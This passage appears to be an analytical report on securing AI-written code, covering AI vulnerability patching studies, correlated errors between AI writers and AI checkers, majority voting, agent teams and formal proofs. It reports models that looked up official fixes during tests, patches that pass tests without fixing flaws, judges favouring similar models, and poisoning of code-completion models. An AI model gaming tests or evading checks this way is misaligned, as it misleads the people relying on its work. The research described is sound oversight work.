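A function that deletes a file may be harmless if only an administrator's script calls it, but dangerous if a public web page does. That page may not exist yet when a model writes the function. Someone searching the finished system for flaws can see both the function and the page that calls it.

Thinking longer about the function won't help the writer here, and a reviewer who sees only that code should have the same difficulty. Every method that judged the code alone did poorly on the *SPLASH* tasks that test an unstated limit. The missing resource limits in Theori's audit are a practical example. This explanation therefore predicts a gap between writing one part of the code and searching all of it, but not between writing and reviewing the same isolated part.

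Le and colleagues also tried FALCON with coding agents working in real projects. It raised the share of tasks that passed the security tests by only three to five percentage points, far less than on short tasks. Without FALCON, one agent running GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93% of tasks and the security tests on 28%. Missing facts may be part of the reason, but these agents could open the project's other files. They may not have looked at the right ones. FALCON also attacked only the parts of the program that an agent had changed.

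The models in Siddiq and colleagues' study often reported high confidence despite missing context. In a second test, they had to repair a known vulnerability in a real project, given a selection of its files. In 70% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, they put their chance of success at 80% or more but did not produce a secure, working repair. For short programs, this happened in 9% to 17% of cases. Repairing a project is a different task from writing a function, so missing context alone doesn't explain the size of the increase.

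### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of this discussion rests on a general belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) says this is often true and calls it "verification asymmetry". Factoring is a typical example. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication.

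Finding an input that crashes a program may take weeks, but running the program on that input takes seconds, so an AI's vulnerability report is often easy to check. Checking a program that an AI wrote may be as hard as writing it correctly, because confirming that it has no vulnerabilities would require examining every relevant behaviour or producing a formal proof.

West and colleagues (2023) seemed to find the opposite of the general belief in an influential early study, *The Generative AI Paradox*. They proposed that AI models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to do the same. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. On ten of them, at least one model was better than people at producing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list. In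 the summarising task, GPT-4 always picked correctly when the wrong options were obviously off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

This conflicts with the evidence from security less directly than it seems to. West and colleagues asked whether models are worse at checking than people who produce equally good work. A model could be worse at checking than those people and still be better at checking than at producing. The difficulty of checking also depends on how subtle the errors are. A vulnerable program that passes all its ordinary tests is much closer to the subtly wrong summaries in their study than to the off-topic ones.

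*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) argues that people use "generation-verification gap" for at least three different things. In computational problems such as factoring, finding a solution takes more work than checking it. In matters of taste, someone may recognise great writing without being able to produce it. With facts, a model may accept a correct answer that it can't yet recall.

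Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise correct answers before they could produce them, and in most cases more training closed the gap. Further training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models lost the ability to produce the answers faster than the ability to recognise them. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one too.

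This is only an analogy, because code is not a list of facts. But part of secure programming consists of facts, such as which functions are unsafe and what to use instead. If models learn these facts the same way, more practice at writing secure code should close that part of the gap. A model reviewing code might also keep approving a method after the advice has changed, unless its training included the fact that the old method is no longer safe.

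*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that as models get stronger, they get worse at checking their own solutions and better at checking those of other model families. Models tend to favor answers that resemble their own reasoning. A stronger model could therefore make fewer mistakes but catch a smaller share of the ones it makes.

### What better models should change

Better models should close much of the gap between finding and avoiding flaws when the flaws are familiar and have standard fixes. Models often know the fix already, and will often use it if they are told about the danger. Developers can reward models for writing code that resists attacks as well as passing ordinary tests. Existing models can also do better if teams give them more rounds of revision and test each draft by attacking it, though the small gains in real projects show that this is harder outside short tasks.

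The rest of the gap comes from the task itself and will remain as models improve, because a finder needs only one flaw while a writer has to avoid them all. A stronger model may be better at looking up how a system works or asking about it, but it can't work out a permission rule that the system's owners haven't decided on.

Improvement also has to keep pace with the size of the programs. In the example with 100 points, cutting the error rate at each point from 1% to 0.1% reduces the share of programs with a flaw from 63% to just under 10%. If people then use the better model to write programs with 1,000 such points, the share returns to 63%.

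## When AI systems fix what they find

Unlike an ordinary coding request, a request to repair a known vulnerability identifies the code as unsafe and usually includes how an attacker can exploit it. Models avoid many risks once somebody names them and, as this would suggest, repair is one of the easier kinds of secure programming when the code is short. In large programs, the best current models nearly always stop the attack they are shown, but they fix the underlying flaw much less often.

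### The steps of a repair

*PATCHEVAL* (2025) divides an expert's work into finding the flawed code and its cause, designing a fix that changes as little as possible, and checking both that the attack fails and that everything else still works.

When a file contains a row longer than the file's stated width, the invented image viewer fails at the line that copies the row into memory.

The cause may lie earlier, in code that accepts the width without checking it against the data. The viewer's thumbnail code may rely on the same unchecked width, and a patch at the crash site would then leave that code open to attack.

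The obvious fix is to reject any file whose rows are longer than the stated width, but this would reject many ordinary pictures if the format pads each row to a multiple of four bytes, as some real formats do. A better patch would copy only the picture and skip the padding.

The next step is to replay the malicious file, and the bad patch passes because the viewer no longer opens the file. The patch may also pass the viewer's existing tests if none of the test pictures has padding.

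### 1Password's six vulnerabilities

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of 1Password's research unit, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on patching six serious flaws in software such as Linux and Google Chrome. The unit published the results in August 2026 as *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The researchers chose flaws disclosed between March and May, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each official fix had changed several files, functions or code paths.

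The models worked from nine prompts in three arrangements: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of a validator, or exploring freely. With 20 attempts at each combination, the two models produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the full breakdown of the other 6,080.

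| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one attack path open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

Even in the first two rows, some patches were unsound. 1Password reports that more than a third of them blocked the route to a dangerous operation without removing the operation. One of the six flaws, in a toolkit called Spring AI, let an attacker's text reach a component that could run it as code. Both models often patched this by neutralising selected characters in the text. A robust fix would replace the component with a restricted version, so that the attacker's choice of characters wouldn't matter.

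The grades are not very reliable. The model that wrote each patch and the other model both graded it, and the researchers averaged the two grades. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique by flyingpenguin, points out that, according to the paper, the automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. Some of the mismatches may have been between two kinds of failure, and those would not affect the 26%.

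The critique also cites two grading errors from the paper that made the patches look better than they were. One of the six flaws, known as Copy Fail, lets someone with an ordinary Linux account take full control of the machine. The official fix, which the graders used as their answer key, contained a counting error that the kernel's developers corrected in their next change. The models' patches repeated that error 248 times, and the graders noticed it 24 times. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a flaw from 4.5% to about 8%. The Chrome flaw was that the program kept using memory it had already released. About 40% of the patches that took the right general approach only moved this mistake into a function that runs later, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

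*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) lists arithmetic errors and missing references to earlier research, and notes that Trail of Bits has called the benchmark misleading. Trail of Bits has a stake in the argument because it works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, and the 1Password paper uses two patches from that programme as a case study in the limits of AI patching. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes to 19 projects in the first week, but that count doesn't show how many were correct.

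### The effect of guidance

A developer who asks for a patch usually suggests what caused the flaw and how to fix it. In the August results, correct guidance raised the share of clean fixes to 65%, and wrong guidance cut it to 15.2%. 1Password's revised account gives 31% and 15%, and does not explain why the first figure halved. The harm from wrong guidance is therefore better established than any benefit from correct guidance.

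HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」* reports two more of the August results. Without a suggested fix, 24.7% of patches were clean, compared with only 7.4% when the suggested fix was plausible but wrong. In some runs, a model used its tools to gather information that contradicted the prompt, then followed the prompt anyway.

This is a risk for any pipeline that passes its own findings to a patching model. Reproducing a crash confirms that a flaw exists, but not that the finder correctly explained its cause. If the explanation is wrong, the patching model starts with the kind of guidance that did the most damage here.

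*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) found that explaining a flaw's cause and remedy to the AI helped more than a bare warning from the static analyser CodeQL on two of three benchmarks of short programs. CodeQL also judged the repairs, so some of the gain may have come from satisfying CodeQL rather than fixing the flaws.

### Whether unreviewed patches do net harm

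Mierczuk and colleagues call the expected value of an AI patch without human review "a net-negative by a considerable margin". In support, their abstract reports that highly automated repair was more likely to change the program's behaviour, add flaws or hide existing ones than to fix the flaw it targeted.

Expected value also depends on how much each outcome matters. Let closing the flaw be worth 1. Let *b* be the cost of breaking something else, *f* the cost of wrongly believing that the flaw is gone, and *n* the cost of a new flaw. With the shares in the table, an unreviewed patch is worth on average

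0.484 − 0.201*b* − 0.515*f* − 0.045*n*

The first number is the share of patches that closed the original flaw, including those that did other damage. If a new flaw is as bad as the old one (*n* = 1) and *b* and *f* are equal, the average turns negative once both exceed about 0.61. A patch that stops a bank from processing payments could easily do more harm than that. For a hobby project whose owner would otherwise have left the flaw open for a year, *b* and *f* might both be close to zero. The researchers' conclusion is plausible for important software, but the frequencies alone don't establish it.

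The frequencies also don't apply to vulnerabilities in general. The 6,080 patches are a large sample of how two models handle six flaws, but they cover very few vulnerabilities. Each flaw accounts for about a sixth of the average, so replacing one that the models never fixed with one they always fixed would raise the clean-fix rate by about 17 percentage points. The researchers also picked flaws with complicated fixes. Tim Jarrett of Veracode says in CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* that automation can easily patch some flaws, such as SQL injection, while others need more context or a person's help. The study also left out newer models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the article.

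There is no human baseline either. The Linux developers' own first fix for Copy Fail was defective, and *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) found several other defective official patches, for flaws that let users do things they shouldn't. For three of those flaws, at least one AI patch passed both the attack test and the functional tests. For another flaw, disclosed in Apache InLong in 2023, some AI patches also protected a second deletion function with the same flaw, which had gone unnoticed for more than three years. Picking the best of many AI patches overstates how well the models do, and their patches were still limited overall. But a fair measure of harm would compare AI patches with the ones that busy maintainers actually write.

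### Repairing short pieces of code

The highest repair rates come from small tasks. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* used static analysers and a manual check to identify 56 vulnerabilities in 2,315 snippets of C, C++ and C# that developers had obtained from ChatGPT. It then tested whether three models could find and repair them.

GPT-4.1 detected 46 of the flaws and repaired 42, Claude Opus 4.1 detected 45 and repaired 43, and GPT-5 repaired all 44 that it detected. The models therefore repaired 75–79% of all the flaws, up from roughly 50% for GPT-4o in October 2024. In almost all the 2025 failures, the model did not detect the flaw. In 1Password's test, by contrast, the models were told about the flaw from the start and still usually failed to fix it properly.

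The size of the repair probably accounts for much of this difference. A missing length check in a snippet may need one new line, and no other file depends on it. The standard of proof was also lower. Many snippets were incomplete and wouldn't compile, so the researchers couldn't test the surrounding program and judged the repairs by reading them and scanning them again. The 75–80% figure is a reasonable estimate for local fixes to flaws that a scanner can detect.

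The same pattern appeared with much weaker models. In *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (2021), 982 of 19,600 patches for real projects (5%) repaired the flaw, compared with 28% of patches for small programs that the researchers had written. Short, local fixes also worked best in that study.

### Why passing tests is weaker than a correct fix

A correct patch has to stop every attack that uses the flaw and keep the software working correctly on every legitimate input, but a test suite checks only a few of each. A patch that rejects only the malicious file used in the test would pass. So would a patch that removes the whole feature, if no other test uses it.

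Earlier models often failed to stop even the original exploit. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a test of twelve models on 23 Python vulnerabilities in which the best model stopped the original exploit for only five (21.7%). Newer agents have almost solved that part of the problem. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 213 repair tasks in C and C++ projects, and the best three stopped the original exploit more than 97% of the time.

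When the researchers then used a fuzzer to generate related attacks on the same flaw, the top agents' success rates fell to between 75% and 82%. Finally, they gave the patched programs ordinary inputs, compared the output with that of a correctly repaired version and ran the project's unit tests. Only about half of the patches passed every check. Across all 11 agents, testing patches against only the original attack overstated success by a factor of 1.83.

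One example comes from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes didn't, and the part of mruby that runs the program crashed when it treated an ordinary value as the address of a list. The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the value was a list.

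The agent's check stopped the reported crash but left two problems. Other functions read their arguments through code without the check, so a similar operation on an array still read memory it shouldn't. And if the first argument was a list, the check passed and mruby continued with the wrong arguments, so the patched program gave a wrong answer with no crash to reveal the error.

These tasks are harder than average because Shen and colleagues selected flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so "about half" isn't a general success rate. In an existing benchmark of 300 flaws, 92 were of this kind. In 64% of those 92, the patch from OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still changed a function listed in the crash report and stopped the attack.

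Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, found a similar gap without that selection. They collected 112 security bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests developers added when fixing each bug. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), patches from the newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests about 61% of the time.

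One of the bugs was in PHP's `range` function, which crashed on `range(9.9, [])`. A defensive patch can stop the crash by rejecting any argument of an unexpected type. But PHP lets callers mix numbers and text, so `range(9.9, '0')` should convert the text and return a list of numbers. The patch turns that valid call into an error, and PHP's older tests didn't cover the call.

Strict tests can also reject valid fixes. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) found that five security tests were doing this, and correcting them raised each model's score by three to seven points. A developer's test may also accept only one of several reasonable behaviours. Such a test is good evidence of what the developers wanted, but that isn't always the only safe behaviour.

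Scores on known flaws may also overstate agents' ability, because the official fix may be in the training data or accessible during the test. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches on the existing benchmark closely resembled the developers' own. In tests by Le, Shi and Xing, an agent with web search left on fetched the official fix within its first four actions.

### Systems that test their own patches

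Some repair systems, such as Google DeepMind's CodeMender, test their own patches. How much this helps depends on what they test. Suppose 40% of a hypothetical model's drafts are correct, 30% block only the known attack, and 30% don't block even that. The system replays the known attack against each draft and generates a new draft whenever the attack succeeds. If the drafts are independent, the system will eventually produce a passing patch for every flaw, but only 57% of those patches will be correct. Retrying therefore raises the share of flaws with a wrong patch that looks right from 30% to 43%.

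Retrying therefore needs a stricter test. Shen and colleagues used related attacks to expose failures in about one in five of the top agents' patches, and a repair system could generate such attacks itself. It could also compare the old and new versions' output on ordinary inputs, which would catch the image viewer that rejects padded pictures. The comparison works less well when the old version already gave wrong answers, as mruby did.

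Better automatic checks still miss errors. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of patches by Claude Code and by a leading system from the AI Cyber Challenge, in which 16% to 38% were wrong even though they could pass every automatic check. Spending more didn't solve the hardest tasks in *PatchBench* either. All 11 agents failed the same 67 of the 213 tasks, and results levelled off well before the spending limit. Anthropic's advice to 1Password after the study was to verify patches by running them rather than reading them, and to keep experts in the software as the final reviewers for now.

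### What a reviewer has to check

Someone reviewing a patch should first work out where the program goes wrong, which may be long before it crashes. The reviewer should be suspicious of a patch that only adds a check where the program crashes, although that is often the right place for a fix. If the patch filters dangerous input, the reviewer should ask whether the program could do without the dangerous operation.

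The next step is to look for other routes to the same flaw, such as mruby's array operations or InLong's second deletion function. The attack supplied with a report normally demonstrates only one. Searching for other code that relies on the same assumption is slow for a person, and an AI tool can help.

The reviewer then has to consider unusual but valid inputs, such as padded pictures or a call that mixes numbers with text. To do this, the reviewer must know what behavior users have been promised, which may be documented or known only to the maintainers. Tests written by the patching model are weak evidence because they may be based on the same misunderstanding as the patch.

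A patch is new code and can contain new flaws, so the reviewer has to read it as critically as any other change. An official fix is useful for comparison but can be wrong, as the one for Copy Fail was. In 1Password's study, generating and automatically validating a patch cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. Neither figure includes the cost of confirming that the patch closes the flaw and preserves what the program is meant to do.

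## Using one AI to check another

A second AI model could take over much of this reviewing. Models often recognise flaws in code, including their own, and a review costs little. How much a team can rely on this check depends on how often the checker misses flaws and whether it tends to miss the kinds the writer tends to produce.

### How a flaw gets past both models

Suppose one model writes a vulnerability into 30% of its programs, and another model misses 30% of the vulnerabilities it reviews. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the writer's mistakes, 9% of programs (30% of 30%) will contain an escape, a flaw that gets past both models. Otherwise, the rates can't simply be multiplied. Ghanem gives a formula for the general case, adapted from a probability model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for programs written by separate teams.

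Let *b* be the chance that the writer introduces a flaw on a given task, and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. Both vary from task to task. If E stands for the average over all tasks, the share of programs with an escape is

E[*bt*] = E[*b*]E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when *b* and *t* tend to be high on the same tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with *b* and *t* both at 0.1, and half are hard, with both at 0.5. Both averages are still 0.3, but flaws escape on 1% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. The covariance is the four-point difference between that and 9%, the product of the averages.

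Dividing 13 by 9 gives 1.44, which Ghanem calls the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the two models fail independently, and a ratio below 1 means that the checker tends to do better where the writer fails.

The two models in this example need not be related, because some tasks may be hard for any model. The correlated checker is still useful, since it cuts the share of flawed programs from 30% to 13%. A stronger checker might miss 5% of flaws on easy tasks and 25% on hard ones. The ratio would still be 1.44, but 6.5% of programs would contain a flaw that escaped the checker. A fully independent checker that misses 30% of flaws on every task would do worse, leaving 9% of programs flawed. A team should therefore choose a checker by its escape rate and use the ratio to understand why flaws escape.

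Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio by comparing the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws with its miss rate on independently planted flaws. In the example, these rates are 43% and 30%. The planted flaws would have to be as subtle as the natural ones, or the ratio would be above 1 even for an independent checker. In Blain and Noiseux's self-review test, models missed 19 of their own 89 flaws, but they reviewed no independently planted ones, so the ratio is unknown.

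Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher when the writer and checker are the same model or had similar training. A model that has learned to treat an unsafe pattern as normal may write it and also approve it. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured it across writing, defending and testing software.

If it is right, existing rules about independence have a gap. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two companies can satisfy all three conditions and still license the same AI model. Even models from different vendors may have learned from the same public code or been given the same misleading prompt or specification.

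Shared training data could also help an attacker. Ghanem cites experiments in which a handful of crafted files steered a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions. A checker trained on the same files might not flag those suggestions.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the classic test of whether human programmers make independent mistakes. Working from the same specification without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Such experiments were motivated by the hope that a system could run several versions and take the majority answer, so that one programmer's mistake would rarely matter. But on a million random tests, the programs failed together far more often than independent mistakes would explain.

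*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed a screening test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake. Part of the specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that would cover them. Programs from different agents and in all three languages made this mistake.

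Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that voting is useful, but the average was skewed by one poor program, which failed 10,469 tests, more than half of all the failures. The other two programs in a vote usually corrected its errors. Another 18 programs each failed between 100 and 1,000 tests, and the worst votes failed 419.

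Those numbers fit a group of 18 programs that all fail the same 419 tests. Three programs picked at random would include at least two from that group about 31% of the time, so the average vote would fail about 131 tests (31% of 419). Voting therefore removed mistakes that only one of the three programs made, but failed when at least two made the same mistake. If the programs had failed independently, the average vote would have failed fewer than one of the million tests.

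A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), also found that voting helped only modestly. The researchers had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems and discarded programs that failed basic tests. Voting among five of the remaining programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%.

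Using different models therefore helps, but using a better one may help more, since no combination in the study beat the strongest model, GPT-OSS, on its own. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the change meant including a request for an unconventional solution.

Programs written by people are another source of variety. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, 2026) combined AI-written programs with ones people had written before such models were common. They found that pairing programs could improve reliability, especially when the two came from different sources, though the gain varied with the problem and the programming language.

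All these experiments compare one program with another, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model reviews code. A model may notice a mistake when reading code even if it would make the same mistake when writing it. The experiments also concern wrong answers, not vulnerabilities.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared how 130 models answered multiple-choice questions. They measured how much more often two models agreed, including on the same wrong answer, than would be expected by chance given their accuracy. Among pairs of models with similar accuracy from different developers, the more accurate pairs made more similar mistakes. If this continues, AI checkers will become less independent of the models they check as people come to rely on them more.

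Other research on exam-style questions has found similar results. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that larger, more accurate ones had more closely correlated errors. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Their manual inspection suggests this is because weaker models shared simple errors that the strongest models avoided, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs.

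The two results may be compatible. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability, while the least similar pair in the coding study combined its strongest model with a much weaker one, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Pairs of strong models gained only moderately from voting. A strong model's mistakes could therefore differ from a weak model's but resemble another strong model's. Neither study covers the strongest current models or measures security flaws.

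A checker may also be too lenient with code that resembles its own. Earlier research found that models acting as judges prefer their own answers, and Goel and colleagues found that they also favor answers from similar models. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

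*Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that the usual measure of self-preference doesn't account for the possibility that a judge scores its own answers higher because they are better. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that all nine of their judges favoured models similar to themselves. But their judges were marking answers to exam questions, and a security reviewer that has to find a specific fault has less room for favouritism.

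Correlated errors also limit the gain from adding reviewers. If every pair of reviewers has the same error correlation *r*, *N* reviewers are worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. In forecasting tests, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those levels, ten runs of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models are worth about 2.2.

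*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though their training data probably included the answers to some of the forecasting questions. Forecasting is very different from reviewing code, so these correlations may not apply to code review.

### Review by a different model

Song tested AI review directly on 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. The study compared reviews by the same model in new sessions with reviews by GPT-5.4. Two Claude reviews found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by each model found 56.7%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

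The mixed pair missed 65 errors, meaning neither model caught them. If the models' misses had been independent, their individual success rates would have left about 54 errors missed by both, so the overlap was about 20% more than chance. Two reviews by the same Claude model missed 86 errors.

Neither reviewer was clearly better on the ten documents that were code. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors (40%, against Claude's 37%), but a larger share of its reports didn't match one. Other models raised some false alarms because they didn't recognise features or tools that Claude had mentioned and reported them as non-existent. Asking Claude to review again in the same conversation gave the worst overall results of the ten methods tested.

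These results are tentative. The errors weren't chosen for their relevance to security, and software scored the reports by matching line numbers and keywords. The 56.7% also came from one of the better pairs of runs, and other mixed pairs found as little as 44.7%.

A reviewer that rewrites the code can also make it worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming-contest tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A reviewing model read each draft without running it and returned a final version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed the tests.

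| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke thirteen. Claude greatly improved GPT-5.5's programs when it reviewed them, but using both models this way cost $0.44 per task, while Claude working alone cost $0.23 and did slightly better. On these tasks, a team with both models would have done best to let Claude write the programs and skip the review. A team could also keep the original draft unless a test showed that the reviewer's version was better.

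An AI checker can benefit from sharing tendencies with the AI that wrote the code. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests written by AI models concentrate on the kinds of mistake that models make. The tests missed bugs in human-written code much more often than bugs in AI-written code, whereas a simple theory of shared blind spots predicts the opposite. The bugs in the AI-written code may also have been easier to expose.

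### Agents in teams

Companies increasingly divide a project among several agents, which can change how carefully each one checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No solution could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

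Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents wrote software whose detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than that of software written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's performance alone, or in a team on one task, was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a team on another task.

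Adding review didn't consistently close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review one another, having the manager review everything, and telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to test the finished system, to notice that it was missing cases, and to fix the problem if they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues describe this as diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent completes its own part and none takes charge of the result. The evidence was weaker for the news task.

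The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety requirements document. On the sepsis task, this combination brought every model's teams back to roughly the level of a single agent.

None of the tasks involved finding vulnerabilities, and the single agents chose a different balance between safety and cost, not necessarily the correct one. Still, the result is relevant to flaws that depend on how the parts of a program fit together. If each reviewer sees only one part, they may all fail to check whether a permission rule holds across the whole program. Dividing the review this way raises *t* in Ghanem's formula for such flaws, even though the model is the same.

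### Conventional tools and proofs

Ghanem considers deterministic tools such as sanitisers a more independent check than another model for the types of flaw those tools cover, because their judgements don't come from the data used to train the model that wrote the code.

Fuzzers can miss a flaw that causes no crash. The static analysers in Blain and Noiseux's test missed nearly all of the proven flaws, so replacing an AI checker with them would have been a mistake.

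A tool can also stop being an independent check once the coding agent has used it. Suppose an analyser detects 40% of the flaws in a model's code. If the agent already runs that analyser and fixes everything it reports, running it again before release will find nothing, because only the other 60% remain. Training a model to satisfy the analyser can have the same effect. Teams that let agents use a tool while writing code therefore need a different one for the final check.

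Formal proofs offer more certainty than testing because a proof checker confirms that a program meets a formal specification on every possible input. However, *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) explains that a checker can accept a proof that establishes nothing useful. For example, an AI system that writes both the program and its specification could require only a condition that is always true, which any program would meet.

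One way to find gaps in a specification is to turn it into a test and give the test wrong answers. If the test accepts one, the specification is incomplete. This catches an omission only if somebody thinks of a wrong answer that reveals it. For example, a specification might require users to log in before they can read medical records, but not limit them to the records they are entitled to see. A program could be proved to meet that specification and still expose every patient's records to anyone who logs in. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the compiler and hardware, as Ghanem notes of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness.

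In some systems, a person confirms the specification. Livshits describes one called Astrogator, in which a user approves a precise statement of what a program should do, and software compares the AI's code with it. In a test of 1,260 programs, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. Livshits objects that the cases it can't settle still go to developers, who may simply accept them.

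### The flaws that searches leave behind

Livshits makes a more general case against using AI to secure AI-written code. The most valuable vulnerabilities tend to require long chains of unusual conditions, such as an error that occurs only under heavy load, and a checker with a limited budget can't explore all these paths. Defenders also have to avoid disrupting the systems they test, while attackers can concentrate on one target and keep trying, perhaps with a stronger model.

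Suppose a program has 100 rare flaws, and each run of a checker has an independent 0.1% chance of finding each one. After 1,000 runs, the defender will have found and fixed about 63, leaving 37. An attacker who then runs the same checker only 100 times, a tenth as often as the defender, has about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the remaining flaws.

The same problem recurs whenever models improve. Livshits warns that code may withstand today's models but not next year's. OpenAI's two scans of the Linux kernel, three months apart, suggest that this can happen in less than a year.

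But this argument applies to any search with a limited budget, including one by people. It would favour people or conventional tools over AI only if they were better at finding rare flaws, and the available evidence mostly suggests they are not. In DARPA's contest, the AI systems found 22 planted flaws that an ordinary fuzzer missed, while the fuzzer, judging by the totals, found only two that the AI systems missed. Livshits also accepts that AI has found unknown vulnerabilities in software that experts and fuzzers had already examined heavily.

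Those discoveries don't prove that AI is better at finding rare flaws in general. When AI searches code that people have already searched, any flaws it finds are ones people missed. A fair test would also have people search code that AI had already examined, or give both the same time and money to look for newly planted rare flaws. Livshits cites no such comparison. Until somebody makes one, the argument is a weak reason to replace the AI with a person, though it is a good reason not to treat an AI review that finds no flaws as proof of safety.

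Livshits proposes restricting what the model can write. For example, the generator could insert a bounds check at every array access or sanitize all text before it goes into a web page. Unlike a search for vulnerabilities, such a rule also protects rare code paths that no tester would have reached.

Enforcing these rules during generation is difficult because most language models write a program from beginning to end. A half-finished program that hasn't yet cleaned a visitor's text may do so later, so the generator can't determine whether to block it. Livshits therefore proposes, but doesn't test, using diffusion models, which produce the whole program together and would let the generator apply rules to all of it.

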